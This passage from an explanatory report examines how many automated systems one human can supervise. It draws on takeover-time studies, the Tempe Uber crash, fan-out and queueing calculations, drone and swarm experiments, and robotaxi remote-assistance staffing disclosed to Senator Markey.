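The finding about secondary tasks needs even more caution. In the pedestrian scenario, the estimated effect of the memory test was close to zero, but the margin of error included slowing or speeding up drivers by more than two seconds, nearly as long as a typical takeover time. Both tasks also left the driver's eyes and hands free, so the experiment gives no reason to let drivers hold a phone, which slowed them by more than a second in the pooled studies. The experiment does show that designers should measure takeover time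 separately for each kind of hazard, and that a driver's response can continue for many seconds after the first touch of the brake.

### Failures without a warning

Drivers received a request to take over in 93% of the takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected. de Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, argue that this makes much of the research unrealistic. They cite an analysis of 159,840 occasions on which automated test cars returned to manual control, three-quarters of which were initiated by the human. Some of those interventions were probably unnecessary precautions. Still, a safety driver who waited for a request would often have waited too long.

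De Winter, who worked on the 2019 analysis, and his co-authors also question the standard 7-second warning. To give that much warning at 120 kilometres an hour, the car would have to detect the obstacle reliably from 233 metres away. A car that can do that can presumably brake by itself, so it is unclear why it should hand a dangerous situation to somebody who is not driving. Takeover requests make more sense for roadworks and exits, where the car could use a map to give the driver 20 seconds or more.

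Without an alarm, the first step of the takeover has no fixed length. A driver who looks down for five seconds just as a hazard appears can lose all five before the other steps begin. In the experiments, the alarm saved only 0.58 seconds on average, but people in a simulator are expecting something to happen.

The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows how such a failure develops. An Uber test car struck her at night as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles an hour, with one operator on board to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

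| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down, towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; software classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Laser sensor (lidar) detects an unknown object; software assumes it is stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Software classes her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
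| 1.5 | Software finds an object partly in the path and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Steering is no longer possible; a one-second delay begins | Looking down |
| About 1 | Delay continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Car starts to slow and sounds an alert | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Automation disengages | Takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The software detected the pedestrian early but did not recognize that she was crossing. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent emergency braking after false alarms, and relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. Uber had also switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own system was driving.

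At 44 miles an hour, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared has to start braking about 1.4 seconds before impact to stop in time. The operator had not yet looked up by then, and the alert came more than a second later. Even an alert at 1.5 seconds, when the software first found an object in the car's path, would have left the operator a tenth of a second to start braking. An alert at the first radar detection would have allowed about four seconds, but if the car sounded an alarm for every object beside the road, its operator would soon learn to ignore alarms.

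The accident also shows that a takeover time can be misleading. The operator took the wheel 0.18 seconds after the alert, which would be an excellent result in a simulator, but she was almost certainly reacting to what she had seen when she looked up rather than to the alert.

The Safety Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction by a television show streaming on her phone as the probable cause, and cited Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its failure to address complacency as contributing factors. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier. The design depended on a supervisor watching the road at every moment, but Uber had done little to ensure that operators did so.

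### Grades of readiness

A designer can specify how ready a supervisor must be by setting what they may do while the system runs. The estimates below give the shortest time budget that seems to justify allowing each state. The budget runs from the alarm or first visible sign to the last moment when taking over would still help. These estimates are starting points for testing, not established limits.

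| What the supervisor may do | Can catch a failure without an alarm | Time budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep hands on the controls and eyes on the system | Yes, if the failure is visible | 3 to 5 seconds |
| Keep eyes on the system, with hands free | Yes, if the failure is visible | 6 to 10 seconds |
| Do other work at the post | Only by chance | 30 seconds or more |
| Be elsewhere, awake and on call | No | 30 minutes or more |
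| Sleep while on call | No | An hour or more |

The first estimate is based on old braking experiments in ordinary cars, in which de Winter and colleagues report that drivers took up to 1.65 seconds on average in demanding conditions. The second is based on the average of 2.14 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found for partial automation, where drivers are supposed to watch the road. Both estimates allow at least two or three times the average to cover slow responders. The third is slightly longer than the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers took, which is cautious for an emergency but reasonable when nobody knows how absorbed the supervisor will be.

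The last two depend mostly on local arrangements. An on-call engineer has to answer the phone, travel or log in, and then work out what the plant is doing, which took Bainbridge's process operators 15 to 30 minutes at the start of an ordinary shift. An engineer who was asleep will also be groggy, which can last half an hour. Someone napping at the post doesn't have to travel but still wakes up groggy. The pooled driving studies do not help here, because drivers who have closed their eyes for an experiment are not necessarily asleep.

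On these estimates, the plant operator with a 16-minute budget can do other work in the control room but cannot be on call at home. The driver with 4.5 seconds needs their eyes on the road and probably their hands on the wheel. If the owner wants that driver to be free to read, the car has to either give a much earlier alarm or be able to stop safely when nobody responds, so that a slow response is only an inconvenience.

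The permitted state also has to match the state people are in. The Tempe operator's job required her to watch the road, but she was looking at a phone, so her real state was closer to doing other work at the post. An owner who cannot enforce a grade, by driver monitoring or otherwise, should plan for the next one down. A higher grade also doesn't help with failures the supervisor can't see, such as when a failed sensor keeps a display showing normal readings.

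### Skill

A supervisor who notices a failure in time still has to know how to respond. Bainbridge argued that manual skill and knowledge of the process fade when a machine does the work. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested the two separately in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation, graded their flying, and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about.

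The pilots, even those who said they seldom practised, could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

Pilots who have thoroughly learned to fly by hand seem to keep much of the skill, so Bainbridge may have been too pessimistic about people like them. This does not show that someone who has never done the job manually would manage as well. The skills that had declined most are also the ones a supervisor needs first, because a pilot who has not recognised that an instrument has failed may fly in the wrong direction despite good manual control.

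The experiment did not test the same pilots before and after years of automated flying, so it cannot show how much skill each had lost. Some may never have been good at navigating without a map. The researchers found that performance on the thinking tasks was related to how often pilots' minds wandered from the flight while the automation was on. They suggest that pilots keep these skills by following what the automation does. This is plausible, but it could also be that pilots who find navigation difficult are quicker to leave it to the computer and think about something else.

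A readiness requirement should test more than manual handling. An airline that checks only whether its pilots can fly a smooth approach by hand will miss the skill that is more likely to be weak, which is recognising an unexpected failure and working through it without the usual displays. The test should include such a failure.

Being awake, being aware of the problem and being able to deal with it are therefore separate requirements. The Tempe operator was awake and presumably able to drive, but was not aware of the pedestrian. Some of Casner's pilots were awake and knew they had to navigate by themselves, but had difficulty doing it. A longer time budget helps most with awareness, since a person who looks up late can use the extra seconds to work out what is happening. It helps much less if the person has never learned how to deal with the failure.

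## Calculating how many systems one person can supervise

A driver or plant operator with one system can give it their full attention when it fails, but a supervisor with ten or a hundred may already be dealing with one when another fails. How many systems one person can supervise depends mainly on how long each runs without help and how long the help takes.

Neglect time (NT) is how long a system performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the supervisor needs to bring it back to an acceptable state. Suppose a delivery robot runs for 540 seconds before it needs help, and the help takes 60 seconds. In each 600-second cycle the robot takes up a tenth of the supervisor's time, so ten such robots would take up all of it. This number is the fan-out (FO):

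FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1 = 540 / 60 + 1 = 10.

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, introduced fan-out in 2003 to measure how many mobile robots one person can supervise. If the neglect time is nine times the interaction time, the fan-out is 10, because nine robots run by themselves while one receives help. Doubling the neglect time raises the fan-out to 19, and so does halving the interaction time, so better controls can help as much as better automation.

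### When the formula holds

The calculation treats the robots as identical. For a mixed fleet, a designer can add up the share of the supervisor's time that each system needs, IT / (NT + IT), and stop adding systems before the total reaches 100%. A robot that needs 60 seconds of help in every 240 takes a quarter of the supervisor's time, which leaves room for seven of the ordinary robots.

The robots must also be independent, so that trouble with one does not cause trouble with the others. Their requests must arrive one at a time, each just as the supervisor finishes the previous one. Switching between robots must take no time or effort, as if the supervisor knew at once what each robot had been doing and what had gone wrong.

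Even if all of this were true, fan-out would be an upper limit rather than a staffing level, because ten robots would keep the supervisor busy 100% of the time, leaving none for phone calls, log entries or rest. Under the 70% utilization guideline, one person could supervise only seven.

Neglect time also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. A robot that loses a sensor needs help at once, but one whose navigation slowly drifts needs help only when the error passes a limit somebody has chosen. For the same robot, a stricter limit shortens the neglect time and lowers the fan-out.

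### Measuring the two times

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, found neglect time surprisingly hard to measure. They placed simulated robots at random points in a maze and timed how long each ran before it reached its goal or got stuck. These times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. People turned robots back when they saw a dead end ahead, and gave them short errands because they did not trust them with long ones.

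Olsen and Wood therefore used activity time (AT), which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their formula is FO = AT / IT. If the robot keeps working during the interaction, activity time includes both neglect time and interaction time, and the result matches the first formula. If the robot stands still during the interaction, activity time equals neglect time, and the fan-out in the example is nine instead of ten. The supervisor still looks after ten robots, but only nine are working at any moment. Published figures may give either number, which matters when comparing them.

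To test the formula, Olsen and Wood held races with cash prizes. Groups of eight people each directed 18 simulated robots through mazes to find ten targets. One kind of robot stopped at any obstacle, another bounced off and tried again, and a third planned a path around nearby obstacles. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving at once.

| Robot | Dense obstacles | Fewer obstacles | Dense obstacles, low-resolution screen |
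|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

The planning robot's fan-out ranged from 4 to 9 with the same software and commands. A supplier's figure is therefore of little use without the conditions in which the supplier measured it.

Interaction happens largely in a person's head, so Olsen and Wood could not time it directly. They estimated interaction time by dividing activity time by fan-out, then checked whether the estimate was the same for all three robots, as it should be if the controls are identical. It was the same with the full-resolution screen. With the low-resolution screen, it was clearly higher for the robot that stops. This is fairly weak support for the formula, since they used the formula itself to calculate interaction time. The robots also never crashed, and any movement counted as useful work.

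Motivation also affected fan-out, which rose when there were prizes. In earlier sessions without races, some paid students had kept fewer robots going than they could have managed. A short race for money probably produces a higher fan-out than a supervisor could sustain for a whole shift.

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling its situation, solving its problem and giving the command. Choosing and recalling probably take longer in a larger fleet, so a measurement made with one robot would underestimate the interaction time for a fleet. Suppose that solving the problem and giving the command take 40 seconds, and that each robot in the fleet adds 2 seconds of choosing and recalling. With one robot, an interaction takes 42 seconds, and the formula gives a fan-out of almost 14. But with 14 robots, each interaction would take 68 seconds. The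 calculated fan-out equals the fleet size only at ten robots, when an interaction takes 60 seconds.

### Adding the time systems spend waiting

A system that needs help may also have to wait for it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, identify three kinds of waiting for drones, or unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs):

- waiting during the interaction (WTI), while the supervisor works out what to do;
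- waiting in the queue (WTQ), while the supervisor deals with another vehicle;
- waiting through a loss of situation awareness (WTSA), because the supervisor has not noticed that the vehicle needs help.

They count the first as part of interaction time and add up the others:

WT = ΣWTQ + ΣWTSA

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

If the delivery robots wait an average of 30 seconds before each interaction, the fan-out falls from 10 to 7 (540 / (60 + 30) + 1 = 7).

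The correction makes most sense for waits caused by problems that nobody has noticed. Cummings and Mitchell recorded these waits only when the person was not busy with anything else, so they are wasted supervising time. When a vehicle waits in a queue, the supervisor is working on another one, and the formula already counts that work as interaction time, so adding the wait counts the same minutes twice. Queueing time also depends on the size of the fleet, so a wait measured with four vehicles is a poor guide to the wait with ten. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person can control, not a prediction.

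They applied the formula to a simulation in which 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four drones attacking air defences. Three people had a table of times and targets, three had a graphical timeline, and three had a timeline with advice on avoiding busy periods. For the remaining three, the software armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds, an arrangement called management by exception. Each person did one session with seven events that required a change of plan and another with 13.

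Waiting averaged 82 seconds during interactions, 35 seconds in the queue, and 264 seconds when nobody had noticed the problem. In the busier session, including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the kind of help. The 36% drop occurred under management by exception, which relieved people of routine actions but still required them to notice when a plan no longer worked.

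The advice on busy periods seems to have backfired. People who received it kept adjusting the schedule to remove predicted conflicts and lost track of the drones. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these people were not effectively controlling even four drones in the busier session.

The percentages are rough because only three people received each kind of help. Everyone supervised four drones, so the 67% is a fall in calculated capacity, and nobody observed a supervisor failing at the larger number. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so the waits in seconds do not apply to real missions. Unnoticed problems accounted for most of the waiting, 63% in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one, and this is the finding most likely to hold elsewhere. If it does, a display that makes problems obvious may add more capacity than quicker controls.

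### Requests that arrive at random

Requests for help can form a queue even when the supervisor notices every one immediately. Suppose that, on average, each system sends a request every 30 minutes and the supervisor takes 45 seconds to handle it. The supervisor would be fully busy with 1,800 seconds / 45 seconds = 40 systems.

Assume that requests arrive at random, with no connection between one and the next, and that the supervisor takes them in order. Assume also that they vary widely in length, following an exponential distribution, in which about one in 20 takes at least three times the average. If *u* is the utilization and *S* the average time a request takes, queueing theory gives

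average wait = *S* × *u* / (1 − *u*).

| Systems | Utilization | Average wait | Requests that wait over two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 45 seconds | 13% |
| 30 | 75% | 135 seconds | 39% |
| 36 | 90% | 405 seconds | 69% |
| 40 | 100% | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |

Going from 30 systems to 36 adds a fifth to the work but triples the average wait. The supervisor needs spare time to clear a queue, and that spare time falls from 25% to 10%. Variation in the length of requests also makes waits longer. If every request took exactly 45 seconds, the average waits would be half as long.

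The table assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however many systems are already waiting. But a stopped system may not send another request until someone restarts it. If the average 30 minutes to its next request are counted from the restart, the average wait with 36 systems is about 135 seconds instead of 405. The queue is shorter because stopped systems do no work and so send no requests, which means the overload reduces the owner's output.

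Waiting may be acceptable for a floor-cleaning robot that has stopped in an empty corridor, but not for a small drone with five minutes of battery left or a car stopped in a motorway lane. Cummings and Mitchell note that waiting can be extremely hazardous even for an underwater vehicle that has surfaced to communicate. A reported ratio of robotaxis to remote assistants therefore means little unless one knows what a car does while it waits.

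The estimate fails when requests arrive together, which can happen because systems often share a network, a software version or the same weather. If a network fault makes all 20 systems request help at once, the last waits more than 14 minutes and the average wait is about seven minutes, even though the supervisor's long-run utilization is still about 50%. With 36 systems, the last waits 26 minutes.

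Utilization also determines how long the supervisor takes to catch up. Suppose ten extra requests arrive together, adding 450 seconds of work, while ordinary requests continue at their usual rate. On average, a supervisor at 50% utilization clears the backlog in 15 minutes. At 90%, it takes 75 minutes, during which another shared fault could occur.

### From following each system to triage

A supervisor with a few systems can follow what each one is doing and plan ahead for it. With more, the supervisor starts to leave systems alone until something goes wrong, and then has to triage the problems. For each new problem, the supervisor has to work out again what that system is doing, and may not have looked at it for half an hour.

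Cummings and Mitchell call this rebuilding "cognitive reorientation" and treat it as a switching cost. They could not measure it because their software recorded which drone a person had selected, but not when the person understood its situation. A programmer who switches between coding agents working in parallel presumably has to reorient in a similar way.

An experiment with drone pilots shows the change from planning to triage, and what happens when a fleet grows beyond its calculated fan-out. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built a mixed-reality display that shows a fleet of drones as miniatures above a model city. The simulated drones inspected buildings by themselves, but pilots could take one over or change its route. The researchers used timings from three pilot studies and the rate of events in the simulation to estimate how much attention each drone would need.

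| Work | How often for each drone | Time | Share of the pilot's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch it after charging | Every 526 seconds | 5 seconds | 1.0% |
| Steer it by hand after a fault or warning | 0.4 times in 7 minutes | 38 seconds | 3.6% |
| Change its route | 0.4 times in 7 minutes | 51 seconds | 4.9% |

Each drone thus needs an interaction every 263 seconds, and each interaction takes 24.81 seconds, on average. Using Olsen and Wood's formula, the researchers calculated a fan-out of 263 / 24.81, or about 10.6 drones. They then had six experienced pilots each supervise 5, 10 and 15 drones for seven minutes at a time. They paused the simulation to ask the pilots what was happening, and scored the answers from 0 to 1.

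| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated utilization | 47% | 94% | 141% |
| Awareness of the drones' condition | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload rating, out of 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

With 15 drones, the pilots' calculated utilization was 141%, which should be impossible, but they coped to some extent by changing how they worked. The fleet covered about 480 points, compared with 380 for ten drones. The pilots intervened more with five drones, and one described rerouting them to finish the smaller buildings first. With 15, he said, he concentrated on keeping them safe and had little attention left for strategy. Another repeatedly ran through a mental checklist of the drones' spacing, progress, warnings and batteries.

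Route changes account for about half of the estimated work. If a pilot gave them up, each drone would need 4.6% of the pilot's time, and 15 drones would bring utilization to 69%. The fan-out therefore depends on which tasks the supervisor is willing to drop. An owner who expects the supervisor to improve the work as well as prevent accidents should plan for a smaller fleet.

Xu and colleagues call the calculated limit of 10.6 drones an upper bound and regard five to ten as the more practical range. Pilots' awareness of the drones' condition fell most between five and ten drones, so staying below the calculated limit did not ensure that pilots stayed well informed. One pilot was comfortable with five, thought ten would be pushing it, and would fly 15 only in a simulator.

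Six pilots are too few to locate a limit precisely, and their scores varied widely. The lower coverage per drone at 15 also doesn't prove that the pilots were overloaded. The buildings had only 532 points to inspect, so the drones may have been running out of work by the end. Olsen and Wood found the same problem in their mazes and called it task saturation, which can make a person's capacity look smaller than it is.

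### One commander and a hundred robots

One person can direct a much larger fleet by giving orders to groups. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. Its evidence comes from an exercise that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran at a US Army training town in November 2021. Two commanders, usually working one at a time, wore virtual-reality headsets and directed a mixture of ground robots, drones and simulated vehicles. On 16 November, one of them deployed 103 different vehicles in a two-hour shift.

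The mission plan for that shift opened with eight orders, such as surveying a building. Each order went to several vehicles, so the commander did not attend to them one by one. Software could pick suitable vehicles, which planned their own routes and returned to base when their batteries ran low. In an Oregon State University account, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who chooses a play and makes minor adjustments.

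For a swarm like this, the fan-out formula should count groups. Suppose 100 robots work in five groups of 20, and each group runs for 540 seconds and then needs 120 seconds of attention. The fan-out is 540 / 120 + 1 = 5.5 groups, so one person can direct all 100 robots. But if the 20 robots in one group get stuck for different reasons, and each needs 60 seconds of attention, that person has 20 minutes of work.

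Every five seconds, software estimated the commanders' workload from measures such as heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. Only 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates, about 3%, showed overload, but they came in clusters. On 16 November, with official visitors watching, the commander sent out as many vehicles as possible at once. Many blocked each other near the launch area, and simulated enemies disabled others. During the visit, 16% of the estimates showed overload. Later, the estimates showed overload for three and a half minutes while the commander tried to work out which vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries.

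The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It came the next day during a network fault, while the commander was trying to get the system working again with 30 simulated vehicles. Half an hour later the commander was running more than 100 simulated vehicles, and the workload estimates stayed mostly in the normal range. The number of vehicles mattered less than how many things were going wrong. Simulated vehicles could not block each other, however, which removed one common source of individual problems.

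During the same shift, the team launched real drones in strong wind, and some of the older ones soon began to fall from the sky. This required an immediate response, and colleagues pressed the commander to order them back. The commander could not do so for several minutes because the display was not receiving position data.

Grouping also depends on trusting the software that assigns the vehicles. The other commander reported feeling "red lined" when that trust failed. In one case the software would mix real and simulated drones. The number of individual vehicles then mattered again, because the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger people in the launch area.

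The study is good evidence that a skilled person can direct a large swarm in groups, but much weaker evidence about ordinary supervisors. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and had used it for years. They also had support from a field crew that changed batteries and watched for hazards, and from other people who ran the network and passed on messages. The researchers could not measure visual workload because the headset left no room for an eye tracker. They used an average from a model of a different task instead, although the job depended heavily on vision.

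Adams and colleagues measured neither neglect time nor interaction time, so their results can neither confirm nor refute the fan-out formula. They recorded the commanders' workload but not how long each vehicle waited for help. A commander could have a normal workload while a disabled robot sat unnoticed, and this kind of waiting dominated Cummings and Mitchell's simulation.

### When the fleet changes size

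Robots break down, recharge and rejoin a mission, so the number under supervision may change from minute to minute. The fan-out formula does not account for what the supervisor was doing a moment earlier. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested whether this omission matters. In two online studies, 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and people reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

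The ratings depended partly on the previous clip. Compared with when the number of drones had not changed, people tended to rate the workload the same or lower after a small increase, and the same or higher after a small decrease. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a gradual increase helps people adjust, while the effort of watching a larger swarm still affects them after the swarm shrinks. These effects faded when the number changed by eight or more.

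A simpler explanation is that people gave ratings close to their last one. Someone who has just rated a larger swarm as a 5 may also give a slightly smaller swarm a 5, whether or not any strain remains. The accuracy scores fit this explanation, since small changes in swarm size had little effect on how often people named the right colour. Accuracy did fall after increases of eight or more, and it improved after decreases of that size.

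The study gives some reason to add systems to a supervisor's fleet a few at a time, particularly when the supervisor is taking over a colleague's systems mid-shift. A sudden transfer also brings a dozen unfamiliar situations at once, which the clips did not test. However, watching dots for seven seconds is very different from supervising drones, and software could report a missing drone by itself. The study also provides no neglect or interaction times.

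### How much capacity to leave spare

It is safer to set the size of a fleet by first determining how long a system can wait without harm, then calculating how many systems one person can serve within that time. In the earlier example, each system needed help once every 30 minutes, for 45 seconds each time. The figures below are based on the same queueing assumptions and a requirement that the supervisor start on at least 99% of requests within the safe wait.

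| Longest safe wait | Systems per supervisor | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 4 | 10% |
| 5 minutes | 17 | 43% |
| 10 minutes | 27 | 68% |
| 30 minutes | 35 | 88% |

The systems and the supervisor are the same in every row, and the fan-out is always 40. The supervisor needs to keep nine-tenths of their time spare if a system can wait only two minutes, but hardly any if it can wait half an hour.

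This calculation does not cover shared faults, so the designer should also work out what happens when a network failure or a storm affects the whole fleet. If all 27 systems developed a fault at once, the last one would wait almost 20 minutes, twice the safe limit. The owner could assign fewer systems to each supervisor, put extra people on call, or design one command that puts every system in a safe state. The single command may be the most useful because it does not take longer as the fleet grows.

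Records of the longest times that systems waited for a supervisor, and of what each system did while waiting, are a better guide to how many systems one person can supervise than average utilization. A manager who sees supervisors idle for a third of the shift may mistake this spare capacity for waste and give them more systems. Nothing may seem to go wrong for weeks, because most requests are routine and most waits do no harm.

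A supervisor who is busy for only 10% of a shift would face the problem of underload for hours. Where systems can safely wait two minutes for a supervisor, hiring one person for every four systems could therefore be both expensive and unreliable. Spending the money on a safe fallback state would help more, because the systems could then wait longer. If they could wait ten minutes instead of two, one person could supervise almost seven times as many and would have more to do.

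## Staffing the supervision of vehicle and drone fleets

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for some 3,000 driverless taxis, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is 43 cars per person, about four times the fan-out of 10.6 that Xu and colleagues calculated for drone pilots. But such ratios mean little unless we know what the supervisors do. The drone pilots had their whole fleet in view, while Waymo's staff watch a car only after it sends a request.

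### Four supervisory jobs

A safety driver sits in the vehicle, watches the road and has a few seconds to correct a mistake. The Tempe operator had this job. Each vehicle needs its own safety driver, so companies use them mainly while they are still testing. In CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026), safety operators in Singapore reject the idea that they "sit there and do nothing". They have to learn to drive left-hand-drive vehicles, which are unusual there, and they give feedback on how the vehicle performs. Giving feedback may help them stay attentive, since they have to follow what the automation does. Their accounts are good evidence of what the job involves, but weaker evidence that they would catch a rare failure, because people often don't notice when their attention slips.

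A remote adviser answers requests from vehicles that keep control of their own driving. All seven companies that US Senator Edward Markey questioned in February 2026 use remote advisers in some form. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that staff at Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, can offer information or advice but cannot drive. If nobody answers, the lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Advisers need to be at their desks, know the rules of the road and understand an unfamiliar scene within seconds, but they don't need fast reflexes because the vehicle does not depend on an immediate answer.

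Bad advice can still cause harm. The companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous suggestions, but his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an adviser gave it incorrect information. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors show a cyclist there, but it is less able to reject a wrong answer about what a scene means, because it sent the request to settle that question.

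A remote monitor watches vehicles continuously and has to notice problems that the vehicles do not report. This job has all the difficulties of a long watch, plus the delay in the video. It isn't always clear whether a company uses remote monitors. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wrote in its reply to Markey that its staff monitor the fleet, but also that they are not "in the loop" until a vehicle sends a request. Tesla may have put its monitors on the road instead, where a count of remote staff would not include them. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in January 2026 that its taxis in Austin had no safety monitor in the car, but Electrek reported, according to Futurism, that Tesla appeared to have people follow the taxis in other cars for the whole trip.

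A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates over a network link. Tesla told Markey that its staff may do this only after every other intervention has failed. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and the car then limits them to 10 miles an hour. This lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

The speed limit makes sense because the remote driver sees the road after a delay. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 miles an hour and 5.4 metres at 40. Tesla did not disclose its delay. Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car out of a fast lane at 2 miles an hour with the steering at fixed angles, but told Markey it had never used the tool outside training.

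### What the published ratios leave out

WeRide and Pony AI, two Chinese robotaxi companies, have discussed their staffing ratios on calls with investors. The figures below come from Elektroniktidningen (2026), a Swedish electronics magazine, which took them from a newsletter that covered the calls. The newsletter calculated Waymo's figure by dividing the number of vehicles in its fleet by the number of staff on duty.

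| Company | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2026 | 43 |
| WeRide, 2025 | 40 |
| WeRide, a year earlier | 10 |
| WeRide in Saudi Arabia | 3 |
| Pony AI | 20 |

Elektroniktidningen treats the ratio of cars to supervisors as a measure of how mature the technology is, though it acknowledges that the services differ in many ways. WeRide's rise from 10 to 40 in a year probably reflects better automation. But the company's figure of 3 in Saudi Arabia shows how much the ratio also depends on where the cars run. A company may overstaff a new service until it knows how many people it needs, or because a regulator insists on it.

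The staff may also be doing different jobs. Elektroniktidningen describes robotaxi operators in general as advisers, while Changing Lanes, another newsletter, says that WeRide uses actual teleoperation. If WeRide's staff sometimes drive, assigning one person to 40 cars is much bolder than assigning one adviser to 43.

Even Waymo's figure needs adjusting, because its 3,000 cars are not all on the road at once. The company reports over four million miles and 400,000 rides a week. If its cars average 15 miles an hour in service, which is a guess, about 1,600 are on the road at a typical moment, or 23 per person on duty. This average includes the overnight hours, when there are fewer rides, so the evening figure could be quite different.

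The number of rides is a better indication of the workload. With 70 people on duty at all times, staff work 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for about every 34 rides. How busy they are depends on two numbers that Waymo does not publish.

| Requests a person must answer | Time for each | Share of staff time |
|---|---|---|
| One in every ten rides | 30 seconds | 3% |
| One per ride | 30 seconds | 28% |
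| Three per ride | 30 seconds | 85% |
| One per ride | 2 minutes | 113% |

The last row is impossible, so Waymo's published figures rule out some combinations. They are still consistent both with staff who are rarely needed and with staff who are close to overload. The average time per request also doesn't show how long hard cases take. *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (Axios, 2026) describes a police officer who had to move a Waymo car during the response to a shooting. He needed about 30 seconds to get in and nearly another minute, while in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automation and drive to a garage. Waymo said the whole episode took less than three minutes, which is still several times as long as a routine request. A small specialised US team handles such events, and its members could all be busy while staff in the general pool are free.

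### What the companies told Senator Markey

Markey's questions covered most of what an outsider would need to judge the staffing.

| Information | What the companies disclosed |
|---|---|
| Requests per mile or per trip | Nothing from any of the seven |
| Staff on duty | About 70 at Waymo; no numbers from the others |
| Time to answer a request | An average of "a matter of seconds" at Waymo; no worst case from anyone |
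| Time spent on each request | "Typically" only seconds at Waymo |
| Vehicles per supervisor | No official ratio from any of the seven |

The companies mostly called the missing numbers confidential. Waymo argued that competitors could use them to learn about its engineering progress. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, argued that comparisons could mislead because companies count requests differently. Mary Cummings, the fan-out researcher, suspects another motive. Futurism quotes her as saying that publishing the numbers would make it clear "how not-capable these systems really are".

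The refusals alone do not show that the rate is high. Waymo reasonably objects to using a raw count of requests, because its cars resolve the vast majority before anyone answers. Counting only the requests for which the car had to stop and wait would avoid this problem, and regulators could define that count the same way for every company. It would also be more useful than percentages like Motional's. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now, but that share could fall even if the total number of interactions had grown.

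Markey's question about delay produced the least useful answers. He asked how long a vehicle's request waited, on average and at worst, before a person began to deal with it. Several companies answered with the time a signal takes to cross the network. Waymo's median was 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those in the Philippines, where about half its advisers work. The extra tenth of a second each way hardly matters when an adviser takes several seconds to read a scene and reply. Markey's report treats the difference as a serious safety risk, which it would be for remote driving. A long wait for a free adviser could matter far more, and none of the companies said how long that wait can get.

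In their replies, the companies gave more detail about working hours. Aurora's staff work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days at a time. Tesla's typically do 7.5 hours of active work, with two 15-minute breaks and a lunch break. May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo's staff can log out whenever they feel tired, and the system sends their requests to someone else. These staff answer requests rather than watch for rare faults, so the laboratory results on vigilance don't apply to them directly. But an adviser in the eleventh hour of a night shift may well misjudge a scene. A company that logs every session could check this by comparing error rates early and late in the shift.

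### The San Francisco power cut

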